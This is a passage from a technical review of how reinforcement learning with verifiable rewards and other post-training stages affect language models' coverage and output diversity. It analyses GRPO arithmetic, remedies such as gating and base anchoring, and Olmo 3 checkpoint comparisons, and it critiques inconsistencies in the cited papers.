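Yue and colleagues tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies within that limit. Results for larger models rarely compare the trained model with its base model over many samples. The base model of DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished model scored 79.8% with one sample and 90.0% with 64.

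The base model's accuracy is 15.6%, so its coverage with 64 samples could be anywhere from 15.6% to nearly 100%. Only repeated samples from the base model could narrow that range.

Some findings from small models should carry over to larger ones. The basic RLVR reward depends on average accuracy at any scale, so it does not directly encourage keeping solutions that seldom work. The point where the curves cross is much less likely to carry over, since it already varies with the benchmark, the starting model and the length of training. Larger runs can also use more varied problems and solutions from other models, both of which raised coverage in some small experiments. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR might go beyond the base model with better exploration, more training, or tasks in which a model acts repeatedly and learns from the results.

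Long tasks could change the comparison most. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in 4.5 million attempts, so even 1,024 samples have about a 0.02% chance of including a success. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate for each step to 97%, the model completes the long task 40% of the time. Training has then raised coverage from almost zero to nearly 100% at any practical number of samples, even though the base model could already do every step. Such a gain is hard to observe on short mathematics problems, which a base model can solve within a few hundred attempts.

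## How rare correct solutions disappear during reinforcement learning

RLVR rewards only correct answers, yet a trained model can solve fewer problems than its base model when both get hundreds of samples. The most likely explanation is that training seldom rewards correct answers that are rare in the base model. If the base model solves a problem about once in a hundred attempts, hundreds of samples will usually include a correct answer, but the small groups drawn in training seldom will. Training on other problems can then make the correct answer even rarer, and without a correct sample, no reward counteracts this.

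### One update with eight samples

A typical GRPO update draws eight samples for each problem and compares each sample's reward, 1 or 0, with the group's average. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the sample's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the sample's probability.

If one of the eight samples is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong sample gets about −0.38. If four are correct, each correct sample gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the group.

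| Success rate of one sample | Chance that all 8 training samples fail | Coverage with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 43.0% | practically 100% |

A problem with a success rate of 1% therefore counts almost fully towards coverage but gives no training signal in 92% of its groups. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chance of having drawn no correct sample would still be 67% after five visits to the problem and 20% after 20 visits.

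But the rate doesn't stay the same, because a model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose trying small numbers works on thousands of easy training problems. The model will become more likely to start any problem that way, including one it can solve only with algebra. If the success rate on that problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy drops by only 0.9 percentage points, but coverage with 256 samples drops from 92% to 23%. For test problems, which the model never trains on, all of the change comes from training on other problems.

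Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that an idealized form of RLVR can never lower expected coverage. The idealized update adjusts each problem separately and multiplies the probability of all its correct answers by the same factor. With a KL penalty of weight 0.25, for example, it would raise a success rate of 1% to about 36%. Real training has too few samples to find every correct answer and can't adjust problems separately, so the coverage it loses must come from these or other differences from the idealized update.

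### What a higher success rate is worth

Differentiating the coverage formula for one problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, with respect to the success rate p shows how much a small increase in that rate adds to coverage:

marginal value = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For accuracy, the marginal value is always 1. For coverage with 256 samples, it depends heavily on the starting point:

| Success rate | Marginal value for coverage, k = 256 |
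|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 0.1% | 198 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.0005 |
| 12.5% | 0.0000000000004 |

Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 1.1% adds almost two percentage points to coverage on that problem. Raising it from 12.5% to 50% greatly improves accuracy but adds almost nothing to coverage. At a success rate of about 2%, a small improvement raises coverage and accuracy by the same amount.

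Chen and colleagues describe the loss of coverage as a form of overtraining and base their argument on this formula. With eight samples, the lowest nonzero success rate that can be observed is one in eight, or 12.5%. If that were the true rate, coverage with 256 samples would already be complete. Further updates on the problem could not raise coverage, but they could still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often and worsen performance on other problems.

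One success is slightly weaker evidence than the argument implies. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces exactly one success in eight samples 7.5% of the time, and its coverage can still improve. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their training method by averaging the marginal value over the success rates that could have produced the result. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the average for k = 256 is 8.73 after no successes and 0.27 after one, so problems with no observed success are still by far the most valuable for coverage.

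The problems with no success in a group of eight samples are also mixed, since the model could solve some of them with more samples. A problem that 256 samples would solve with 99% probability has about an 87% chance of no success in a group of eight. Larger groups would better separate such problems from the rest. A problem with a success rate of 5% shows no success 66% of the time with eight samples, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

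### Training only where every sample failed

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems. Each version learned only from problems with a particular number of correct samples out of eight, which was zero, one, four or eight. Training only on problems with no correct samples raised coverage with 256 samples above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct samples tended to lower coverage, and the drop grew with the number of correct samples.

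Ordinary GRPO can't learn from a problem when all eight sampled answers are wrong, but this experiment gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not cancel it out when the whole group failed. Each update therefore made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones. When all eight answers were correct, the updates only made those answers more likely, which left less probability for others. Because the experiment changed both the kind of update and the choice of problems, it can't show how much each contributed.

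*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* helps here because it used GRPO on problems of different difficulty without this change to the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH for 512 steps, after removing problems that the trained model still could not solve. They report coverage with 128 samples:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
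| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems kept coverage close to the starting model's, while training on easy ones lowered it on all three benchmarks. Most of the differences are a point or two, but the drop on Minerva is nearly five points. The choice of problems thus seems to affect coverage even with standard rewards.

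Chen and colleagues turned their calculation into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating. It weights each problem by its average marginal value for coverage and skips problems whose weight is very small. In the main experiments they set k to 16, which gives 67% of the weight to groups with no success, 23% to groups with one, 7% to groups with two and 2% to groups with three. The method ignores groups with four or more. They combined it with W-RF, an existing form of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table compares it with W-RF alone, in each case showing results with one sample and then with 256:

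| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5%, 78.5% | 24.4%, 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5%, 73.7% | 38.9%, 77.9% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3%, 77.4% | 36.0%, 79.4% |
| W-RF with gating, 20 epochs | 37.1%, 78.5% | 37.1%, 81.1% |

Gating kept the base model's coverage but lowered accuracy by one or two points. Stopping training early also recovered much of the coverage. W-RF improved on plain REINFORCE, whose coverage fell to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and 72.4% on Minerva, so giving less weight to correct answers also helps.

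On these two benchmarks, gating preserved coverage but did not expand it. On the 2025 AIME competition, coverage rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems. Each result comes from one training run, and the paper's two sets of figures for W-RF on OlympiadBench differ by almost a point, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Which problems a model loses

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, by Todd Zhou, examines the losses by difficulty. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and repeated the training three times. For a separate set of 3,000 problems, he estimated the base model's success rates and divided the problems into four groups:

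- Easy: the base model succeeds in more than 60% of samples.
- Reachable: it succeeds in 10% to 60%.
- Boundary: it succeeds in less than 10%, but 256 samples have more than a 40% chance of solving the problem. This corresponds to success rates from about 0.2% to 10%.
- Out of reach: 256 samples have at most a 40% chance.

He used separate samples to choose the boundary group and to measure the base model's coverage. Otherwise, the same lucky successes could have put a problem in that group and counted as coverage, making a later loss look larger.

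Zhou reports that after GRPO, the model failed to solve an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and that coverage in this group fell by 39 points. The losses were concentrated where the arithmetic predicts, but their size is uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. Another table gives only 201 lost problems across all four groups, which is impossible if both tables count the same thing. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems would also amount to 22 points of coverage, whereas total coverage fell by only about one.

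Zhou also tested a remedy called per-problem base anchoring. Before training on a problem, it draws eight samples from the unchanged base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets the normal GRPO update. If all fail, a KL penalty replaces that update and holds the model close to the base model on that problem. About 70% of the problems received this protection. The results on the Omni-MATH test set were:

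| Model | 1 sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

All three anchored runs beat the matching GRPO runs on both measures, by nearly the same margins each time. The number of lost boundary problems fell from 654 to 91, though this comparison has the same unexplained counts. GRPO itself reduced total coverage by less than a point, which is about as large as the variation between training runs.

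Simpler measures, each tried in one run, achieved part of the gain. Coverage at 256 samples was 70.3% with a KL penalty on every problem, 70.2% with early stopping, and 70.5% when Zhou left the protected problems out of training. The last result fits poorly with his explanation. If GRPO loses rare solutions because it samples too few successes on hard problems, removing those problems should make the loss worse.

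Zhou's advice is also nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. They train mainly on problems where every sample failed, while he protects those problems and trains on the rest. Both methods may work because they limit the damage that updates on easier problems do to harder ones. Chen and colleagues' gating removes many of those updates, and Zhou's anchoring counteracts their effects.

### Counting gains and losses

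A drop in total coverage can hide new successes. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models problem by problem before and after RLVR, using 4,096 or 8,192 samples on mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks. They counted a problem as lost if only the starting model solved it and as gained if only the trained model did. The percentages here divide their counts by the number of problems that could have been lost or gained:

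| Trained model | Lost | Gained | Share of solved problems lost | Share of unsolved problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 175 | 48 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 56 | 28 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 86 | 26 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 23 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 23 | 16 | 0.9% | 3.5% |

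Every model lost more problems than it gained, so total coverage fell slightly. The ProRL result matters most, given the claims made for that model's long training. However, the starting models already solved most of the problems, so far more problems could be lost than gained. In four of the five models, an unsolved problem was more likely to become solved than a solved one was to be lost. The counts therefore don't show that RLVR destroys abilities more readily than it creates them.

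The results also differ greatly between tasks, which the totals do not show. In a puzzle about colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the starting model solved no problems with one sample and 90% with 4,096, while ProRL solved 88% with one sample and all of them with eight. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one sample and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 samples ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

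Some apparent gains and losses after training are due to chance. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 256 samples before training and never in 256 afterwards. If its true success rate hadn't changed, the single success would have been equally likely to fall in either set, so the result is weak evidence of a real loss. If there were five successes before training and none after, the probability of all five falling in the first set by chance would be only about 3%.

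Chen and colleagues applied this test to 976 problems from three benchmarks. After 20 epochs of standard RLVR, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, but it did solve 38 of the other 265. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct samples before training, whereas only three of the 38 gained problems had at least five afterwards. This experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence for the losses than for the gains.

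### A reward that is indifferent to variety

A right-or-wrong reward does not encourage a model to keep several correct answers to the same problem, even with unlimited samples. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum average reward of 1. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore scores the same as one that divides its samples among a hundred correct answers.

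Among all these equally rewarded mixtures, one is closest to the base model. It is the base model conditioned on correctness, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. To construct it, remove all wrong answers and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

filtered probability = base probability / base model's success rate

Suppose the base model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers the other half of the time. The filtered model gives the same correct answers with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. It never makes an error, and the proportions among correct answers are unchanged. Drawing samples from the base model and keeping only the correct ones produces the same distribution.

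To see why no other error-free model is closer, let q be any model that gives only correct answers, a the base model, A its success rate and f the filtered model. For every correct answer, a = A·f. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives:

KL(q, a) = KL(q, f) + log(1/A)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q, f) is zero only when q is the filtered model. Among models that earn the maximum reward, a KL penalty therefore favors the filtered model. As the weight of the penalty approaches zero, the optimal model approaches the filtered model. This agrees with the optimum for preference tuning, since all correct answers have the same reward and so their probabilities grow by the same factor.

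In practice, a model may be unable to match the filtered model exactly and must then trade correctness against variety. Dymetman compares two imperfect models for the five-answer example. One is close to the filtered model but wrong 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. By his figures, the less varied model scores higher on the training objective once the weight of the KL penalty falls below about 0.064, and Yue and colleagues used a weight of 0.001.

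He also demonstrates the effect with a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first token when choosing the third. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, because copying the previous token is an easy way to be correct. With a weight of 0.1, 97% of its outputs are 000.

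Dymetman fitted a model of the same kind to cover the filtered model's answers, but this varied alternative was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Limited capacity is not the only cause of collapse. When he gave the model both previous tokens as input, it could represent the filtered model exactly, yet training with a weak penalty still concentrated its output on few answers. Starting from a model trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced this concentration.

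Larger models show similar losses. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tracked variety only among correct solutions. On a task called PantryPlan, smaller models ended training with almost no variety among their correct solutions, unless the training included replay, which reuses earlier samples. On another task, correct solutions remained concentrated with or without replay.

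Like Dang and colleagues' analysis of REINFORCE, this theory explains the loss of variety better than the loss of coverage. The two do not always go together. When Rath and colleagues tested more varied and less varied models on a hard subset of MATH, the models' coverage differed with few samples but converged as the number of samples grew.

### Early gains and later losses

Models tend to start solving new problems early in training, then lose the ability to solve more and more problems as training continues. In Chen and colleagues' main run, the model could solve 70 of the 265 initially unsolved problems after two epochs but only 38 after 20. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The training problems also became too easy, as the share that the model solved in at least seven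 of eight samples rose from 16% to 64% over the whole run.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems on OlympiadBench and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained five and lost 61, and coverage had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues for the reverse order, in which early training exploits known solutions and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while longer training explores new solutions and expands that range. Both orders may occur, depending on the problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. Coverage kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved, but total coverage fell because the model forgot easier ones. On a benchmark where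 the starting model solves almost nothing, the model would have little to forget, so total coverage would rise.

The "primacy" in that paper's title refers to what a model learns in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers tested its influence with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied GRPO. Coverage fell, but not in a network that started reinforcement learning from random weights. Training on the rare digits raised coverage until the network began to forget the common ones.

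They suggest that RLVR makes only small adjustments to features the model already has, which favours problems those features suit. As evidence, they found that a linear approximation around the starting model closely reproduced the outputs of RLVR models but failed badly for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Their explanation fits the slow progress on hard problems, though a digit classifier is a distant analogy for a language model writing proofs.

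### Lost at the first step

A solution can become rare because the model no longer starts it, even if the model could still finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) uses Countdown to separate failure to start a solution from failure to finish it. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. A puzzle can have many valid solutions, so researchers can see which ones a model's samples reach.

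The study groups solutions into "entrance families" by their first number and operation, such as all those that begin with 4 × something. To test whether a model can still complete solutions in a family, the researchers supply the opening, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. A solver program constructs the openings, so they contain no reasoning copied from another model.

The chance of reaching a solution in a given family is the product of two probabilities:

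chance of success through a family = chance of starting in it × chance of finishing once started

If a model starts a solution in a given family 5% of the time and then finishes correctly 20% of the time, 1% of its samples are correct solutions from that family. Suppose RLVR lowers the first probability to 0.1% and raises the second to 40%. Now only 0.04% of samples are correct solutions from that family, and the chance of seeing at least one in 256 samples falls from 92% to 10%. If the prompt supplied the opening, however, the model would succeed twice as often as before. The study's mathematical analysis predicts this pattern, in which RLVR reduces the model's chance of starting in a family much more than its ability to finish from there.

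On Countdown, losing a family does not necessarily lower coverage in the usual sense, because another family may still solve the puzzle. But if only one family can solve a problem, losing it would make the problem appear unsolvable. The idea also fits the finding in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that changing a few of a base model's tokens, including the first, recovered much of RLVR's accuracy gain.

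The loss of rare correct solutions may not show up in a model's average uncertainty about each token. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL was less certain about individual tokens than its starting model, with average entropy per token rising from 0.44 to 0.52. Yet its final answers varied less, and their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

In longer solutions, the change probably extends beyond the opening. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to problems that ProRL could no longer solve. On AIME 2024, it rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. A change confined to the first few tokens would hardly affect the perplexity of a long solution. However, part of the rise may reflect how much ProRL's writing style differs from Claude's, because perplexity also rose on problems that neither model could solve.

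## Olmo 3: where variety is lost between the base model and the finished one

Most comparisons between a base model and a finished assistant mix several stages of training. Researchers can separate these stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the model after every stage along with the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks. The finished models had lost more than 60% of the base model's variety in meaning, but with 16 samples per problem they solved about as many problems as the base model, or more, on almost every task with checkable answers.

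### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning and answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. According to Ettinger and colleagues, QwQ-32B wrote most of the solutions in mathematics and programming, often as many as 16 for the same problem.

The DPO stage that followed used 200,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so the pairs reflect differences in ability more than in taste. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty. Automatic checks supplied the rewards for mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, and a language model judged the chat answers.

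Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and was trained further on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These came from more sources, including three versions of GPT. A GPT model judged some of its 260,000 preference pairs, and the developers adjusted the data to encourage concise answers. Karouzos and colleagues say its reinforcement learning was the same as Think's, but Ettinger and colleagues list a different, larger set of 171,950 prompts.

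The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. They differ in length of training and in what earned a reward (mathematics, programming, following instructions or a mixture).

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any visible reasoning before comparing them. Their main measure was embedding distance, which Kirk and colleagues also used. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

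| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By these figures, Think kept slightly more variety overall than Instruct, although the paper's abstract describes Think as losing more. Think lost more only in the first stage.

The finished models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. The embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for both finished models, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. A language-model judge still chose the finished models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

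RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the training changed the model very little on many tasks. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61% of problems with one sample, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues report that training with rewards for following instructions preserved 99% of the variety, while training with rewards for working code preserved 88%. Much of that difference comes from CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, where the instruction-following version was twice as varied as the base model.

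### Is the training data responsible?

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods in the same order, but they lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues therefore emphasize the training data more than the method. They argue that two teachers with related training histories write similar answers, and that a model trained to imitate them learns this narrow range. They advise against fine-tuning on answers from only one or two teachers when variety matters.

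The best evidence for this comes from Instruct's training, which started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. That checkpoint had kept 38% of the base model's diversity. More supervised fine-tuning, on data from more sources, raised the figure to 62%, so the same kind of training that had reduced diversity restored some of it when the examples were different.

Part of this recovery came with worse answers. In summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, embedding distance rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but the rate at which a language-model judge preferred the model's summary to the reference fell from 97% to 20%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 92% to 73%. But correct GSM8K solutions also became more varied, so not all of the added variety came from errors.

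The number of teachers is only one of several things that changed. Instruct's training examples also had no reasoning and covered different tasks, and Instruct started from a model that had already been fine-tuned once. No experiment kept the prompts fixed and varied only the number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more than Instruct at the SFT stage on all 15 tasks, but their table shows Instruct losing more on two of them and both losing the same amount on HumanEval.

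They attribute DPO's small effect on Think to SFT having left little diversity to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think still had and more than a third of what Instruct still had. They also suggest that a narrow model gets a weak signal from DPO because both answers in a pair are close to what it would write itself. But Think's pairs came from two Qwen models, and at the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, however varied the model's own answers are. The differences between the two sets of preference data may matter as much as how much diversity each model had before DPO.

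Single tasks also had large swings that the average doesn't show. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 39 points during SFT, regained 21 during DPO and lost 37 during reinforcement learning.

### Coverage before and after preference tuning

The results also compare the same model's coverage before and after DPO, a comparison missing from earlier studies of preference tuning. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 16 samples. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count.

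| Task | Instruct, before DPO | Instruct, after DPO | Think, before DPO | Think, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 83.2% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| MATH, geometry | 61.0% | 54.9% | 59.5% | 61.6% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| MBPP | 54.8% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| IFEval | 90.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| CRUXEval | 73.6% | 84.5% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 24.0% | 20.8% | 21.5% | 13.8% |

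Coverage fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons, but half of the changes are under two points, too small to distinguish from noise on a few hundred problems. Preference tuning seems to have reduced coverage somewhat here, though far less than the loss of variety would lead one to expect. On CRUXEval, DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 63 points, while coverage rose by 11. It lowered Think's diversity by only 8 points, and coverage fell by 9.

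Preference tuning raised coverage on harder mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues compared Think before and after DPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with up to 32 samples per problem. DPO reduced the model's uncertainty about its tokens, but the model solved more problems at every number of samples. Fine-tuning an earlier version of the model on only the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The model could no longer improve by imitating Qwen3 32B, but it could still learn from the contrast between those answers and a weaker model's. Such pairs are unusual, so the result is weak evidence about preference tuning on human opinions.

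### Similar coverage, different variety

GSM8K shows how weakly variety and coverage can be related. Every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 samples, but the models differed widely in diversity and in the accuracy of a single answer:

| Model | Embedding distance | One answer | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.172 | 56% | 80% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.154 | 61% | 83% |
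| Instruct, after SFT | 0.105 | 73% | 84% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.141 | 77% | 86% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.078 | 80% | 88% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.061 | 92% | 93% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.052 | 85% | 89% |
| Think, finished | 0.051 | 93% | 93% |

The finished Think model was less than a third as varied as the base model but had about the same coverage. Training mostly made the model reliable on problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

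With one sample per problem on HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct 81.2%. With 16 samples, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in Think's variety, which makes additional samples repeat the same solution. But by their main measure, embedding distance, Instruct's programs were more alike than Think's (0.093 against 0.117). Measures designed for code support their explanation better, since they show that Instruct's correct programs differed more in structure. Instruct's lead with 16 samples amounts to four problems, as Think failed all 16 times on seven of the 164 problems and Instruct on three.

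### Why voting helped some models more

Majority voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy on GSM8K and only 0.4 points to Think's. Karouzos and colleagues explain that 16 nearly identical correct answers give a vote no independent information. A simpler explanation is that majority-vote accuracy can't exceed coverage, so Think could gain at most about four points, while the base model could gain almost 39.

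A better test compares models with the same accuracy. With one sample, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to the variety of its correct solutions, which were about twice as varied as Think's.

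However, a vote on a mathematics problem counts only final answers, so reaching the correct answer by five different methods adds no more votes than reaching it five times by the same method. Think's lower coverage may be a more direct cause. RL-Zero solved 79.2% of these problems at least once, compared with 68.2% for Think without reasoning. Think's successes were concentrated on fewer problems, which left fewer where voting could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

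Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, where a model's most frequent answer is often the misconception that the question invites.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of correct answer

A model's answers can become less varied because it stops making a range of mistakes, which is harmless, or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone.

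On GSM8K, diversity over all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the loss was still there after removing the wrong answers. The paper's text gives lower shares than its table implies:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers, in the text | Think, from the table | Instruct, from the table |
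|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| GSM8K and MATH | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |

Differences in averaging might explain the small gaps, but not the one for MBPP, where all six Think and Instruct checkpoints give shares of at least 54%. Instruct's share is 62%, which leaves 38% for the removal of wrong answers, so the text may have swapped the two shares.

This changes the paper's conclusions. The discussion section describes the narrowing in mathematics as "modest" and says that genuine narrowing accounts for less of the collapse in code. According to the table, narrowing among correct answers accounts for most of the loss in mathematics and on MBPP. Only HumanEval fits the paper's description, with such narrowing making up about 10% of the loss for Instruct.

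The HumanEval figure is also the least reliable, because the base model wrote so few correct programs to compare. In one table, the model solved 1.6% of the problems with one sample and 14.0% with 16. In another, its accuracy is 18%. The tables can't both be correct if they describe the same samples, because coverage can't be lower than accuracy.

Another weakness is that each model's average covers only the problems on which it gave at least two correct answers, so the base model's average comes from a different and probably easier set than Think's. A fairer split would use only problems that both models solved.

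### Switching off the reasoning

Think's visible reasoning might itself push the model towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer.

Removing the reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks. Embedding distance on GSM8K was 0.052 without reasoning and 0.051 with it, and on HumanEval it fell by half when reasoning was removed. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. Coverage with 16 samples also fell, from 95.7% to 84.1% on HumanEval and from 59.7% to 38.8% on the geometry problems.

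The paper concludes that removing the reasoning restored variety on no task, but its results for summaries contradict this:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, nearly all the lost variety came back, but quality fell. The judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so much of the new variety may come from poor summaries.

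For mathematics and code, the experiment suggests that the model's weights limit the variety of its final answers, rather than the act of reasoning before answering. But Think was not trained to answer without reasoning, so the test can't show how a model would behave if it had learned the same tasks in that format. The measurements also exclude the reasoning, so two samples that reach the same short solution by different routes count as alike.

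### Temperature, marking and familiar problems

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all the models at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At the recommended setting, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the main comparison slightly understates how much variety training removed. They did not try higher temperatures for the trained models. The trained models' coverage might have been better at another setting, as it was for Codex.

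Sixteen samples are also too few to reveal a late crossing like those in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

The marking probably missed many correct answers. Think scored 76.8% on the algebra problems with one sample and 78.8% with 16, but Ettinger and colleagues report 95.1% for the same model on MATH as a whole. The gap is too large to be chance, and most likely arose because the two groups extracted final answers differently. If the marking rejects the way a model usually writes its answers, more samples won't help, and the model's coverage will seem to have stalled.

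Some test problems may also have been in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched that data for sequences of 13 words or symbols that also appear in the benchmarks. Matches with Think's fine-tuning data covered 21.5% of HumanEval's text, and matches with Instruct's covered 30.1%. This overlap is another reason not to read much into Instruct's four-problem lead. GSM8K had almost no overlap, so its results are less likely to be affected.

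### OLMo 2 and other model families

The study is limited to one model family at one size. The closest replication, *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026), uses Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters. It drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 from the base model and from the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The prompts were open-ended, so it did not measure coverage.

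The measure of variety uses a separate language model that reads the ten answers one after another. If the answers are alike, the last one is easy to predict from the other nine. The score is the difficulty of that prediction multiplied by how plausible each answer is on its own, so that nonsense doesn't count as variety.

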